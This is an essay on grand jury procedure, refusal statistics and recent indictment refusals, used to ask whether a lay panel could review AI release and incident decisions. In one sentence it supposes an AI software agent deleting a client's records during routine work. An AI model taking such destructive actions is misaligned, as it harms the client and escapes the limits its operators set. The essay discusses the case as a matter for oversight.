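# Whether a lay review panel modelled on the grand jury could check decisions about AI

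## How a grand jury works and the argument against copying it for AI

A grand jury is a panel of ordinary citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. A trial jury decides guilt later, after hearing both sides and under a much stricter test. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires a grand jury's approval before the federal government can try a civilian for a felony, which is roughly any crime that carries more than a year in prison. The accused can usually waive this requirement. About half of the states have a similar rule, as the law professor Roger Fairfax notes in *Grand Jury*. England, where grand juries began, abolished them in 1933.

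The companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the agencies that regulate them decide when a system is fit for use and what to do when one causes harm. Most of the people affected have no say. A lay panel, made up of ordinary people without expertise in the subject and usually chosen by lot, could review these decisions before they take effect, much as a grand jury reviews a prosecutor's proposed charges. But critics call the grand jury a rubber stamp that would approve a bad case as readily as a good one. If they are right, copying it for AI might be worse than having no panel at all.

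### From the prosecutor to the vote

Suppose a federal prosecutor suspects a bank clerk of stealing from customers' accounts. A grand jury is probably already sitting in the district, since one panel serves for up to 18 months, which can be extended by six, and hears many unrelated cases. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Handbook for Federal Grand Jurors*, the court draws names at random, mostly from voter lists, and a judge directs the selection of 23 qualified people, appoints one as foreperson and instructs them all in their duties. The judge then stays out of the room. According to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*, the jurors usually meet several times a month for around four hours and take several cases in a session.

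The prosecutor brings the bank case to a closed session. Rule 6 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023) lists who may be there besides the jurors: attorneys for the government, the witness under questioning, any necessary interpreter, and someone to record the proceedings. The list does not include a judge, the suspect or a defence lawyer. A witness who wants legal advice has to leave the room to get it. Jurors and prosecutors must keep what they hear secret or risk being held in contempt of court, while witnesses may usually talk about their own testimony. Secrecy shields jurors from pressure, gives a suspect less warning to flee, and protects the reputation of someone whom the government investigates but never charges.

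The prosecutor might call an auditor who has traced the missing money. The prosecutor asks questions first, followed by the foreperson and then any other juror who wants to. Jurors may ask for more witnesses. They don't normally hear from the clerk, who can ask to appear but has no right to. The prosecutor also advises the jurors on the law and drafts the indictment, the formal charge that they approve or reject. So the presenter, the person who puts the case to the panel, is also its legal adviser, and works under looser rules of evidence than at a trial.

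The jurors then decide only whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime was committed and that this person committed it. This standard is far lower than the one for conviction at trial. If the bank's records show transfers from customers' accounts into an account in the clerk's name, the jurors could reasonably find probable cause even though a colleague might have used the clerk's password. At trial, that possibility might be enough for an acquittal.

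Everyone leaves except the jurors and any interpreter needed for a deaf juror, and the jurors discuss the case and vote. If at least 12 vote in favour, the panel returns the indictment to a magistrate judge in open court. If fewer do, the panel has refused to approve the charge, which is called a no-bill. The foreperson must report this promptly in writing so that a suspect in custody can go free.

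Grand jurors may refuse to indict even when they think there is probable cause, and nobody can punish them for it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Federal Grand Jury* (2025). The prosecutor can then put the charge to the same panel again or to a new one, although Justice Department policy calls for the district's chief federal prosecutor to approve this first. An indictment also needs a government attorney's signature. Each side therefore checks the other, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says, but the checks are unequal because jurors cannot take an unsigned indictment to a second prosecutor.

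### How many jurors it takes to block a charge

The rule requires 12 votes to indict, however many jurors attend, so the number who can block a charge by withholding their votes depends on attendance. At the minimum attendance of 16, five jurors are enough. When all 23 attend, it takes 12. Average attendance in fiscal 2024 was nearly 20, according to the Pew Research Center, and with 20 present it takes nine. The share of those present who must agree to indict therefore falls from 75 per cent when 16 attend to about 52 per cent when all 23 do.

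Accounts of the grand jury often say that a majority vote is enough to indict. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back*, by the lawyers Zelinsky and Reiser (2025), describes the requirement as a "simple majority", which is exact only when 22 or 23 jurors are present. An indictment takes 12 votes regardless of attendance, so if 16 jurors are present, a simple majority of nine cannot indict. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against indictment.

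A grand jury needs at least 16 members present, so a minority too small to win a vote can still stop the proceedings by leaving. If 12 of 23 jurors want to indict, for example, eight of the other 11 could walk out and leave only 15. The Congressional Research Service mentions this possibility as an argument for a quorum of 12, which neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has taken up.

Nobody seems to have derived these numbers from a theory of good decisions. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said the maximum was 23 so that twelve would be a majority. A federal court said in 1871 that having more than twelve members kept one or two friends of the accused from defeating a charge and diluted the influence of jurors who bore the accused a grudge. The important point for a copy is that refusal is easy on paper, because less than a third of a small panel can block a charge without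 giving reasons.

### A shield and a tool of investigation

The grand jury began as an instrument of the Crown. In 1166 Henry II had twelve men from each local district, and four from each township within it, name under oath the people they believed had committed crimes. Convictions brought fines and forfeited property into the royal treasury. These early jurors relied on their own knowledge of their neighbours rather than on a prosecutor. Because a grand jury's accusation was necessary, the jurors could also refuse to make it, and in time English grand juries did. In 1681 one refused the Crown's request to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury for high treason.

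The best-known American refusals to indict concern John Peter Zenger, who printed a newspaper that attacked William Cosby, the royal governor of New York. Twice in 1734 the colony's chief justice, an ally of Cosby, pressed grand jurors to act against the paper. In October he told them that if they held back, the resulting disorder might "in part, lye at your Door", according to *A brief narrative of the case and tryal of John Peter Zenger*, published under Zenger's name in 1736. The jurors did not indict. The governor's council had Zenger arrested anyway, and he stayed in jail because he could not meet bail of £400. In January 1735 a grand jury again did not indict him.

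The attorney general then bypassed the grand jury by charging Zenger by "information", an accusation that a prosecutor can bring without citizens' approval. A trial jury acquitted Zenger that August, as the Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Crown v. John Peter Zenger, 1735*. The grand jurors' refusal to endorse the charges had not kept him out of jail or court.

Thirty years later colonial grand jurors refused to indict the editors of the *Boston Gazette* and the leaders of protests against the Stamp Act, a British tax on printed paper. Colonial jurors at times rejected sound cases because they disliked the law or the government behind it. The evidence against Zenger, for example, was strong, according to The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Grand Jury Requirement*.

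The original US Constitution guaranteed trial by jury but gave no right to a grand jury. Critics objected during ratification, and the Fifth Amendment added the right in December 1791. The Anti-Federalists, who distrusted the new central government, saw the grand jury as a check on federal power. *The Improper Use of the Federal Grand Jury* disputes the heroic account of the institution, arguing that the famous refusals to indict were few and that grand juries in both countries have mostly served the government's interests or local prejudice.

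Lawyers call the two roles the shield and the sword. The sword is the power to investigate. In the bank case, the prosecutor could use the grand jury's authority to demand the clerk's account records and make reluctant colleagues testify, even before there was probable cause to suspect anyone. Legally, this power belongs to the jurors. Just Security's *Sword of the People* quotes model instructions in which judges may tell jurors that they can pursue a newly discovered crime even if the government's attorneys object. But the jurors have no investigators and no budget to hire any, and the prosecutor usually fills in the blanks on the subpoena, the order to appear or hand over documents.

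That imbalance underlies the modern complaint about grand juries. Andrew Leipold (1995), in *Why Grand Juries Do Not (and Cannot) Protect the Accused*, reports a common view that they do little to protect people from unfounded charges but investigate only too well. He also observes that their staunchest defenders are prosecutors.

### What a panel on AI would review

A lay panel could review how a developer handled an AI incident. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing it, or acted outside its permitted bounds. For example, a company's software agent might delete a client's records during routine work. The company would then decide how serious the event was, whom to tell, and whether to keep the agent running. A panel could assess whether those decisions were reasonable.

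The panel could also review a release decision, in which a developer or regulator makes an AI model available, restricts it or withdraws it. Grand jurors consider what a person may already have done, but panel members would have to judge what a system might do when strangers use it. Someone would first have to write a standard for them to apply, since probable cause has no ready equivalent here.

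A panel could also review a regulator's decision to open an investigation, order a repair, impose a fine, or leave a complaint alone. A proposed fine is most like an indictment, because a public body wants to use its power against a named party and the panel can refuse. A decision to leave a complaint alone is quite different, because prosecutors can drop a case without asking permission, and grand jurors normally never hear of it.

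The developer, the regulator or an advocate appointed for the purpose might present these cases. Wrong approvals would also harm different people. A grand jury that wrongly approves a charge harms the accused, who at least gets a trial, but if a panel wrongly approved a release, the harm would fall on the public and there might be no later review of the decision.

### The argument against copying it

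The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Grand juries approve almost everything.
2. They do so because the prosecutor controls what they see, and not because the cases are sound.
3. A panel on AI would depend in the same way on the developer or the regulator.
4. So it would approve almost everything, and would lend decisions a legitimacy they had not earned.

Premise 1 is true, at least of the federal courts in recent decades. In fiscal 2016, the latest year for which Pew Research Center found figures on refusals, federal grand juries declined to indict six people and indicted more than 55,000.

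Premise 2 is right that the prosecutor chooses most of the witnesses, arranges the evidence and explains the law. But it also infers that this control produces the approvals, and people who have studied grand juries disagree about that. Leipold agrees with the sceptics that grand juries fail to screen charges, but he blames this less on procedure than on the jurors, who he thinks are not equipped to judge whether evidence is legally sufficient. Fairfax points to the low standard of proof, among other things. The premise also infers that the soundness of the cases does not explain the approvals, but one cannot tell from an approval rate how many of the approved cases were weak.

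Premise 3 is an analogy, unlike the observations before it. A panel is dependent, in the sense used here, if it relies on the presenter for its cases, evidence, legal advice or power to act. A federal grand jury relies on the prosecutor to some degree for all four. Whether a panel on AI would do the same depends on its design, which has not been chosen yet. The analogy is most plausible for evidence, since a developer will usually have the fullest records of how its own system behaved.

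The conclusion makes two predictions. The first, that the panel would approve nearly every case, follows only if the prosecutor's control explains why grand juries do so and the new panel would be dependent in the same way. The American approval record alone cannot establish this. The second prediction, about legitimacy, also assumes that legislators, courts or the public would take the panel's approval as a sign of merit. That is an inference too, though American law offers a precedent. Fairfax notes that courts treat a grand jury's finding of probable cause as settled in the early stages of a case.

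## What near-automatic approval does and does not show

People who claim that grand juries approve almost everything, premise 1 of the sceptical argument, usually quote a joke by Sol Wachtler. The Independent recalls that in 1985, when Wachtler was chief judge of New York's highest court, the *New York Daily News* quoted him as saying that a prosecutor could persuade a grand jury to "indict a ham sandwich". A federal grand jury indicted Wachtler eight years later, as Pew Research Center notes, and he went to prison for harassing a former lover.

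The joke that a grand jury would indict a ham sandwich is about how panels treat hopeless cases. The statistics usually cited with it measure how often panels refuse the cases prosecutors actually bring, and most of those may be good cases. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a panel is a rubber stamp, because it doesn't show whether the panel would approve bad cases too.

### How many refusals, out of how many cases

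The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics used to publish the number of federal no-bills, but the figures stop at fiscal 2016. The average over the decade to 2016 was 15 people a year, according to Pew Research Center. The peak was 23, in 2007, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). *Revenge of the Ham Sandwich* (2025), by the defence lawyers Hockeimer and Gershel, lists the counts for 2013 to 2016. The table shows each count beside the total that people usually quote with it.

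| Fiscal year | Refusals | Usual comparison | What the comparison figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 23 | 68,413 | criminal cases begun |
| 2010 | 11 | about 162,000 | suspects whom prosecutors did not drop |
| 2013 | 5 | 196,969 | all matters concluded |
| 2014 | 14 | 170,161 | all matters concluded |
| 2015 | 19 | 163,005 | all matters concluded |
| 2016 | 6 | 155,615 | all matters concluded |

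The totals in the last column are the problem because they count different things, and several include large numbers of people whose cases never went before a grand jury.

The 2010 figure is the most widely repeated. ABA Journal's *Grand juries almost always indict, federal stats show* took it from the website FiveThirtyEight, which described 162,000 federal cases prosecuted. In 2025 Zelinsky and Reiser wrongly called these cases "proposed federal indictments". The tables from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2013) cover 193,021 suspects. Subtracting the 30,670 whom prosecutors declined to pursue leaves 162,351, which is evidently the source of the number. But magistrate judges, who cannot try felonies, disposed of about 69,000 of those suspects' cases. The 162,000 also excludes the 11 refusals, because the bureau counts no-bills among the cases that prosecutors declined.

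The usual comparison for 2016 gives one refusal in about 26,000. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016* (Motivans, 2020) breaks down the total behind that figure, which includes every potential case on which a federal prosecutor's office spent more than an hour. Prosecutors took 46.4 per cent of the suspects to a district court and dropped 16.4 per cent. Magistrate judges dealt with the other 37.2 per cent, and more than four-fifths of those were immigration cases.

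It is fairer to compare refusals with the number of people grand juries did indict, which was 55,227 in 2016. Six refusals out of 55,233 decisions is 0.011 per cent, or about one in 9,200, which is nearly three times the usual figure but still tiny. This comparison is imperfect too, because the two numbers come from different agencies' records and it counts people rather than charges. A Virginia grand jury exercised some judgement when it approved two charges against James Comey, the former director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and rejected a third, but a count of people would record only an indictment.

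### Refusals that prosecutors later reversed

Since prosecutors can take a refused charge to a second panel, it matters whether the official count includes refusals that did not last.

The bureau's count of no-bills probably leaves out a panel's refusal to indict if another panel later indicts the same person. Motivans lists "no bill" among the reasons why prosecutors declined a case, and the glossary defines a concluded matter as one in which a US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, "has reached a final decision". If one panel refused to indict someone in March and another indicted the same person in April, the final decision would be to prosecute, and the March refusal would not appear among the no-bills. The bureau does not state this as a rule, but it is the natural reading of its definitions.

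On that reading, the six people in 2016 are those whose cases ended with a no-bill, and the true number of refusals was higher by an unknown but probably small amount. Zelinsky and Reiser, a former prosecutor and a former public defender, describe even one refusal as nearly unheard of in their experience, and lawyers would surely have noticed if second panels were overturning hundreds of refusals a year.

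### Almost two indictments an hour

Sceptics can also point to the speed of grand juries. In fiscal 2024, federal grand juries indicted nearly eight people in an average session, which Pew Research Center calculates as almost two per hour. That is about half an hour for each person indicted, which does not sound like much time to decide whether someone should face a felony trial.

But an indictment can name several people at once, such as the members of a drug ring, so the time spent on each case is longer than the time per person. Many cases are also simple. About three in ten defendants in felony cases that began in 2016 faced immigration charges. If the charge is returning to the country after deportation, an agent may need little more than the deportation record and matching fingerprints, and half an hour is plenty. Half an hour would be far too short for a complicated fraud, unless the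 jurors had already heard evidence in earlier sessions. The average pace limits how much scrutiny a typical case can receive, but it doesn't show whether the jurors would have caught a bad case.

### How a vigilant panel and a blind one can have the same record

A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Call a case weak if its evidence falls short of probable cause, so that jurors who applied their own standard correctly would refuse it. Call every other case sound. Then

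refusal rate = w·d + (1 − w)·e

where w is the share of weak cases among those presented, d is the chance that the panel refuses a weak case, and e is the chance that it refuses a sound one. A perfect panel would have d = 1 and e = 0. A rubber stamp has d equal to e.

If e is zero, the 2016 refusal rate of 0.011 per cent equals w times d. If prosecutors were so careful that only 0.02 per cent of their cases were weak, about 11 of the 55,233 people would have faced weak cases. The grand juries refused six cases, so d, the share of weak cases they caught, would be about 54 per cent.

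If instead 5 per cent were weak, or about 2,760 people, the same six refusals would give a d of about 0.2 per cent, and grand juries would have sent more than 2,750 people towards trial on inadequate evidence. The refusal rate is the same in both scenarios, so it cannot show which is true. In the first, the approval rate is high because of a selection effect, in which prosecutors drop the weak cases before the panel sees them.

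Setting e to zero favours the grand jury, because jurors may refuse a sound case if they think the law unjust or the charge too harsh. Some of the six refusals may have been of this kind. If all six were, d would be zero no matter how many weak cases there were.

Since w times d cannot exceed 0.011 per cent, grand juries were not regularly receiving weak cases and refusing a good part of them. If just 1 per cent of cases had been weak, the panels would have caught at most about one in 92 of them. Anyone who defends the 2016 grand juries as effective screeners therefore has to maintain that prosecutors almost never brought them a weak case, while a sceptic has to maintain that prosecutors did so fairly often. Both claims are about prosecutors, although the argument is about the quality of jurors.

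*Grand Juries*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr, attributes the historical indictment rate to "survivor bias" and says the ham-sandwich remark never criticised jurors and only acknowledged that prosecutors screened their cases. The point about survivor bias is good, but the reading of the remark is unconvincing. If a prosecutor could indict a sandwich, d is close to zero. Careful screening would explain why no baseless case had reached the jurors, but not what they would do with one.

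### What could pin down the share of weak cases

One reason to expect w to be small is that the Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors not to bring charges unless the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict at trial, as the magazine Reason points out. This is a much higher standard than probable cause. A prosecutor who follows the manual will hardly ever bring a grand jury a case it should refuse, so the panel will seem to do nothing even if its members are excellent.

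Prosecutors drop many cases. In 2016 they declined to pursue 16,469 suspects for insufficient evidence, about 2,700 for every no-bill. Immigration cases lower the overall rate, because prosecutors declined fewer than 1 per cent of them. They declined about 29 per cent of all other suspects, including 45 per cent of those suspected of fraud and 85 per cent of those suspected of civil rights offences. These figures are too low, because the underlying records leave out matters that prosecutors declined immediately, according to the data catalogue entry for the *Federal Justice Statistics Program*. Prosecutors continued to decline cases after the no-bill figures stopped. Ballard Spahr puts the share of referrals declined between 2020 and 2023 at 22 to 26 per cent.

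All this shows that prosecutors removed many weak cases, but not how many they left in. They screened out 16,469 suspects and might have let through ten more weak cases or two thousand.

Outcomes after indictment provide further evidence. Of the 69,002 felony defendants whose cases ended in district court in 2016, 93.8 per cent were convicted, nearly all by pleading guilty. Another 3,986 had their cases dismissed, and 274 went to trial without being convicted, a figure that includes mistrials. Some of these defendants had waived indictment, so the group differs slightly from the people whom grand juries indicted, but it is close enough for a rough calculation. The next table uses various outcomes as proxies for weak cases and keeps e at zero.

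| Suppose weak cases were as common as ... | w | Weak cases among 55,233 | d, given six refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost perfect screening would allow | 0.02% | 11 | 54% |
| trials that ended without a conviction | 0.4% | 219 | 2.7% |
| the "blind panel" example above | 5% | 2,762 | 0.2% |
| all felony cases that ended without a conviction | 6.2% | 3,410 | 0.18% |

None of these rows is an estimate of how many cases were weak. An acquittal means that the jury had a reasonable doubt, but there may still have been probable cause. The bureau's dismissals include deferred prosecutions, in which the defendant agrees to conditions and the government holds off prosecuting, and a sound case can also be dismissed because a witness disappears. A guilty plea does not prove that the case was sound, because someone facing a long sentence may take a deal even when the evidence is thin, and the weak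 case is then counted as a conviction.

Still, the middle of the table weakens the case for the grand jury. The true w is probably well under 5 per cent, given how many cases prosecutors drop and how rarely prosecutions fail at trial. But even if w were 0.4 per cent, the panels would have caught fewer than one weak case in 30. They could have caught a large share only if earlier screening had removed nearly all the weak cases.

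The direct way to measure d is to give a panel cases already known to be weak and count the refusals. Nobody can do this with real suspects, but the organisers of a panel on AI could mix in invented or long-settled cases with a known flaw, instead of guessing d from the approval rate. For grand juries, the nearest substitute is a period when prosecutors' own standards slipped.

### What happened when the screening loosened

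If the share of weak cases (w) rises while the panel's refusal rates for weak cases (d) and strong cases (e) stay the same, the overall refusal rate changes by the rise in w multiplied by (d − e). A rubber stamp refuses weak and strong cases equally often, so d equals e and its refusal rate stays the same even as more weak cases come in. If the panel can tell weak cases from strong ones and refuses a larger share of the weak ones, its refusal rate goes up.

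Since early 2025 the Justice Department under President Trump has come close to running this experiment. Mediaite's *Trump DOJ Plagued by ‘Unprecedented Errors’* reports that 21 per cent of criminal complaints from the federal prosecutor's office in Washington were dismissed over eight weeks, against 0.5 per cent over the previous ten years. A complaint is a preliminary charge that usually comes before an indictment, so these figures show what was entering the system and are only indirect evidence of what grand jurors saw. Ballard Spahr cites reports that political appointees bypassed the Public Integrity Section, the office that traditionally reviewed cases against elected officials. In Los Angeles, according to Hockeimer and Gershel, supervisors continued with cases against protesters after the prosecutors handling them had advised that the evidence fell short of probable cause.

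Screening did not loosen for every kind of case. ProPublica found that the department closed more than 23,000 criminal cases without prosecution in the administration's first six months, including investigations into terrorism and white-collar crime, while it moved resources to immigration. So w probably rose for protest cases and cases against the president's critics, but there is no particular reason to think it rose for bank robbery.

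The refusals came in just those areas. In July 2025 Sydney Reid was filming immigration officers outside a Washington detention facility when a struggle with federal officers left an FBI agent with a cut hand. Prosecutors sought a felony indictment for assaulting a federal officer, and three grand juries in a row refused. In August Sean Dunn, then a Justice Department employee, threw a sandwich at federal officers in the same city and admitted it to them. A grand jury refused to indict him for a felony too. Prosecutors then charged Reid and Dunn with misdemeanours, which do not require a grand jury. Washington grand juries also refused to indict two people for threatening the president, one of whom had told police that he was drunk and had intellectual disabilities.

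Prosecutors then pursued more prominent people. Grand juries in Norfolk and Alexandria, Virginia, refused to indict Letitia James for mortgage fraud. James, the attorney general of New York, had brought a civil case against Trump. Early in 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video urging members of the armed forces to reject unlawful orders. On 27 October another refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, for lying to Congress about Trump's conduct during the 2021 attack on the Capitol, as ABC News' *DOJ fails to get indictment against ex-Trump aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026) reports. Three days later a Washington grand jury refused to indict someone accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which relays a *New York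 Times* report.

The Los Angeles cases are the clearest evidence that d is above zero. The government's lawyers had judged them weak by the same standard that grand jurors apply, video footage contradicted the official account, and several grand juries refused to indict.

### Whether refusals have really become more common

Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a running record of the administration's setbacks in court, counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals by July 2026. It calls this striking compared with the six refusals in 2016, but that was a low year. The watchdog group CREW, which also used the figure of 18 in September, says the refusals occurred over about a year and a half. That is about 12 a year, below the old average of 15. The two refusals in late October would bring the total to at least 20, which hardly changes the comparison.

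The old official figures came from prosecutors' own database, so they included refusals that were never reported in the press. The new count includes only refusals that became public, and many do not. The rule that makes forepersons report no-bills does not address cases in which no complaint or misdemeanour charge is pending, as NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, observes. The refusal to indict the six members of Congress became public only because unnamed people told reporters. *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (Richer and Tucker, 2026) likewise relied on two people who were not authorised to discuss that refusal. Eighteen is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be several times as high.

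The new count, however, includes refusals that the official series would probably have missed. Reid and Dunn later faced misdemeanour charges, so the bureau would presumably have listed both as prosecuted. The units also differ, since the bureau counted suspects and Just Security counts instances. Counted as suspects, the six members of Congress would equal the national total for 2016.

Nobody can yet show that the national number of refusals has risen, but where refusals occur has plainly changed. Before the autumn of 2025 they were "virtually unheard of" in Chicago, according to a *Chicago Sun-Times* report quoted by Lartey (2026) in *Why Some Jurors and Judges No Longer Trust Trump’s Justice Department*. Federal grand juries there then refused to indict at least three people arrested over protests against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.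 Lartey also describes an Associated Press study of 102 arrests for felony assault on officers at such protests in Chicago and three other cities. If the three Chicago refusals are among those cases, they make up about 3 per cent of them, roughly 270 times the national refusal rate in 2016. The true rate for protest cases would be higher still, because prosecutors did not take all 102 people to a grand jury.

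Better numbers may come from new reporting rules. The federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to notify a judge of every no-bill, and the one in Massachusetts has proposed the same. CREW wants a national rule and published totals. Robert Weisberg, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law that such notices could let Congress see where prosecutors were misusing grand juries. The notices would also supply the refusal counts missing since 2016, although w would still have to be inferred.

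### Weak cases or partisan jurors

Jurors who dislike the administration might refuse sound political cases as well as weak ones, so a rise in refusals among these cases is not necessarily a sign of good screening. In the formula, e would rise for political cases, but the panel would be no better at protecting people from bad charges that it favoured.

Some people close to the events think this is what happened. Marquette Law School's *What Might Explain D.C. Grand Juries' Failures to Indict?* (2025) summarises the views of Josh Blackman, a law professor, and Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington. Blackman accepted that jurors might have been distinguishing felonies from misdemeanours, but seemed to find political bias more plausible. Pirro blamed elitist jurors from the wealthy north-west of the city. The post itself, written by a former Washington grand juror, suggests overcharging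 instead. Prosecutors had been told to seek the most serious charge possible, and the evidence may not have supported every part of it.

Reid's case best supports Blackman and Pirro. Five days before prosecutors disclosed the third refusal, a magistrate judge had found probable cause at a hearing. If the judge was right, three panels refused a case that met their standard. But the law on assaulting officers covers both a misdemeanour and a felony, and the felony requires physical contact. According to Zelinsky and Reiser, the judge found probable cause that Reid had broken that section, which need not mean that the evidence supported the felony. The jurors might also have doubted that Reid knowingly pushed the agent's hand during a scuffle. Dunn's case is harder to explain by gaps in the evidence, since he had confessed on the spot. The jurors there may have thought a felony charge excessive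 for a thrown sandwich, which would be a judgement about proportion rather than probable cause.

For the six members of Congress, the weak-case explanation has support from Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor with no obvious sympathy for them. He wrote in the conservative *National Review* that the statements in the video were "legally unimpeachable" political speech, the Washington Examiner reports.

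The location of the refusals is weaker evidence against a political explanation than some commentators suppose. Ballard Spahr argues that the refusals in Norfolk and Alexandria undermine the idea of a problem confined to one political venue. They do show that it was not only Washington, but both cities vote Democratic, so the political explanation would also predict roughly what happened in the James case. The Associated Press found that prosecutors won no felony convictions in the 12 protest cases that reached a jury in 2025. That is not strong evidence that the cases were weak, because all four cities in the study are strongly Democratic and their trial jurors come from the same population as their grand jurors.

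Outcomes that jurors did not decide are more useful evidence. In the same study, 41 per cent of the cases ended in dismissal and another 34 per cent in pleas to misdemeanours, while only ten of the 102 people pleaded guilty to felony assault. By comparison, 82 per cent of all federal assault defendants in 2024 were convicted. Judges and prosecutors brought about the dismissals and plea deals, and jurors had no vote in them. Prosecutors may have settled for less because they expected hostile juries, but it is hard to believe that they would abandon so many strong cases for that reason alone.

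The Comey case also counts against a purely political account. Comey is one of Trump's best-known opponents, and the charges came before a grand jury in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Jurors voting purely on politics would have rejected all three charges. These jurors approved two and rejected one, so they were evidently judging the individual charges and not only voting on politics, though this doesn't show that they chose correctly.

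Most likely, the share of weak cases rose and grand jurors caught some of them. In a few prominent cases, they probably also refused charges that met the legal standard because they thought the charges excessive or vindictive. The number of weak cases they approved over the same period is unknown, so the refusals show that d is above zero, but not that it is high.

Zelinsky and Reiser also suggest that earlier grand jurors may have approved so readily in part because they trusted federal prosecutors to be fair, and that jurors after 2025 no longer did. If so, d depends on the presenter's reputation and is not fixed for lay panels in general. A trusted presenter could get weak cases through for years before anyone looked harder.

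The refusals also cast doubt on premise 2, which attributes the approvals to the prosecutor's control over what jurors see. Prosecutors had the same control in 2025 as in 2015, and jurors refused anyway. But these cases were also unusual in that jurors could have known a good deal about them before the prosecutor began. The White House had released footage of Dunn's arrest, the lawmakers' video was itself the alleged crime, and Hutchinson had testified at a public hearing. Members of an AI panel reviewing how a company handled the deletion of a client's records would probably first hear of the incident from the company.

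## How the prosecutor controls what the grand jury can decide

The prosecutor's control, which premise 2 of the sceptical argument treats as a single thing, is easier to test as a set of levers, meaning rules or habits that let a presenter influence how a panel votes or what effect its vote has. Prosecutors decide which cases to bring, choose the evidence and explain the law before the vote, and they can look for a way round a refusal afterwards. A reform might remove only one of these levers, so it matters which of them produce the approvals.

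### What the jurors see

In the bank case, the prosecutor called the auditor who had traced the missing money. The prosecutor could instead have called an investigator who had only read the auditor's report. The investigator's testimony would have been hearsay, a witness's account of what someone else said or wrote. Trial courts exclude much hearsay because nobody can question the original source.

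The Supreme Court allowed grand juries to rely on hearsay in *Costello v. United States* (1956). The government had prosecuted Frank Costello for evading income tax and called 144 witnesses at his trial. According to *Behind the Gray Door* (1994), an article in the New York University Law Review, only three had appeared before the grand jury, and they had merely summarised the evidence of the other 141. The Court upheld the indictment. It reasoned that grand jurors had always worked free of technical rules, and that if defendants could challenge the evidence behind an indictment, they could insist on a preliminary trial before the real one.

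Hearsay makes the evidence harder to test, though it doesn't by itself make an approval suspect, because an honest summary can support a sound charge. An investigator who has only read the report probably can't tell the jurors whether the clerk's colleagues shared passwords. *Behind the Gray Door* reports that by the early 1990s prosecutors generally called one federal agent and could finish a presentation in as little as three minutes.

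Grand jurors may also consider evidence that the police obtained illegally. *United States v. Calandra* (1974) began when federal agents searched John Calandra's business in Cleveland for gambling records and took papers that suggested illegal moneylending. A judge ruled the search unlawful. When a grand jury wanted to question Calandra about the papers, he refused to answer. Six justices held that he had to. They said courts exclude illegally seized evidence mainly to discourage unlawful searches, and excluding it from trials already provided most of that deterrence. Excluding it from grand jury proceedings as well would delay investigations and do little more to prevent such searches. The three dissenters thought courts became partners in the illegality when they allowed this use of the evidence.

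*Calandra* probably has little effect on how well jurors screen cases for probable cause, because illegally seized papers can still be accurate. The rule mostly lets through cases that may fail later if a trial judge excludes the papers. Fairfax also sees a practical difficulty in reversing the rule. A confession obtained by beating would clearly be inadmissible, but someone would have to decide the closer cases. Asking a judge would mean litigation before any charge, and relying on the prosecutor's good faith might make the ban on illegally obtained evidence unenforceable.

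### Whether prosecutors must show the other side

*United States v. Williams* (1992) bears more directly on premise 2, because it concerns evidence jurors never see. Prosecutors had accused John Williams, an Oklahoma investor, of misleading banks about his finances. He said they had withheld ledgers, tax returns and sworn testimony from the grand jury showing he had always accounted for the disputed assets the same way, which suggested he had not meant to deceive anyone. A trial judge dismissed the indictment, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that withholding such evidence was not grounds for dismissal.

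Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that because the grand jury belongs to no branch of government, federal judges have no general power to decide what prosecutors must show it. Its job had always been to decide whether there was enough evidence for an accusation, and hearing one side had traditionally been enough for that. Requiring prosecutors to present both sides, he reasoned, would turn an accusing body into one that judged guilt. Scalia also thought it odd to make prosecutors offer evidence that the jurors were free not to hear. And since *Costello* already barred defendants from challenging an indictment for inadequate evidence, he saw no sense in letting them challenge one for incomplete evidence.

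Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, replied that grand jurors cannot protect people from hasty or malicious charges if the prosecutor misleads them. He thought judges had the power to deal with such misconduct, and that the prosecutor's duty of fairness applied even with no judge in the room. He wanted prosecutors to disclose only substantial evidence that they personally knew of and that directly negated guilt, without having to search for everything that might raise a doubt at trial. The Justice Department already told them to do this in its manual.

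Stevens had the better argument about screening. A low standard of proof makes one-sided evidence more dangerous, because a little evidence is enough to meet it if the jurors hear nothing that contradicts it. Scalia reasonably worried about turning the grand jury into a trial, but Stevens's rule would cover only important evidence the prosecutor already had. *Williams* also made abuses harder to discover. A defendant can obtain a grand jury transcript by showing there may be grounds to dismiss the indictment, and the decision left fewer such grounds.

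The Justice Department still tells prosecutors to show grand jurors evidence that favours the suspect, but judges don't dismiss indictments merely because a prosecutor ignored this policy. Several states legally require such disclosure in some circumstances. In 2009, New Mexico's highest court went further and created a procedure for suspects to alert grand jurors to favourable evidence before the vote. This reduces the reliance on prosecutors to present evidence that weakens their own cases.

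New York has adopted several of the reforms that critics of the federal system want. Suspects may testify, and a witness who has given up immunity from prosecution may bring a lawyer, who may advise the witness but not address the jurors. The rules of evidence mostly apply, and a judge can later read the transcript and dismiss a charge that the evidence did not support. Opponents of a right to testify often argue that prosecutors would have to warn suspects, who might then flee or destroy evidence. Fairfax would avoid this by giving the right only to people who already know about the investigation, and notes that most prosecutors would welcome the chance to question them.

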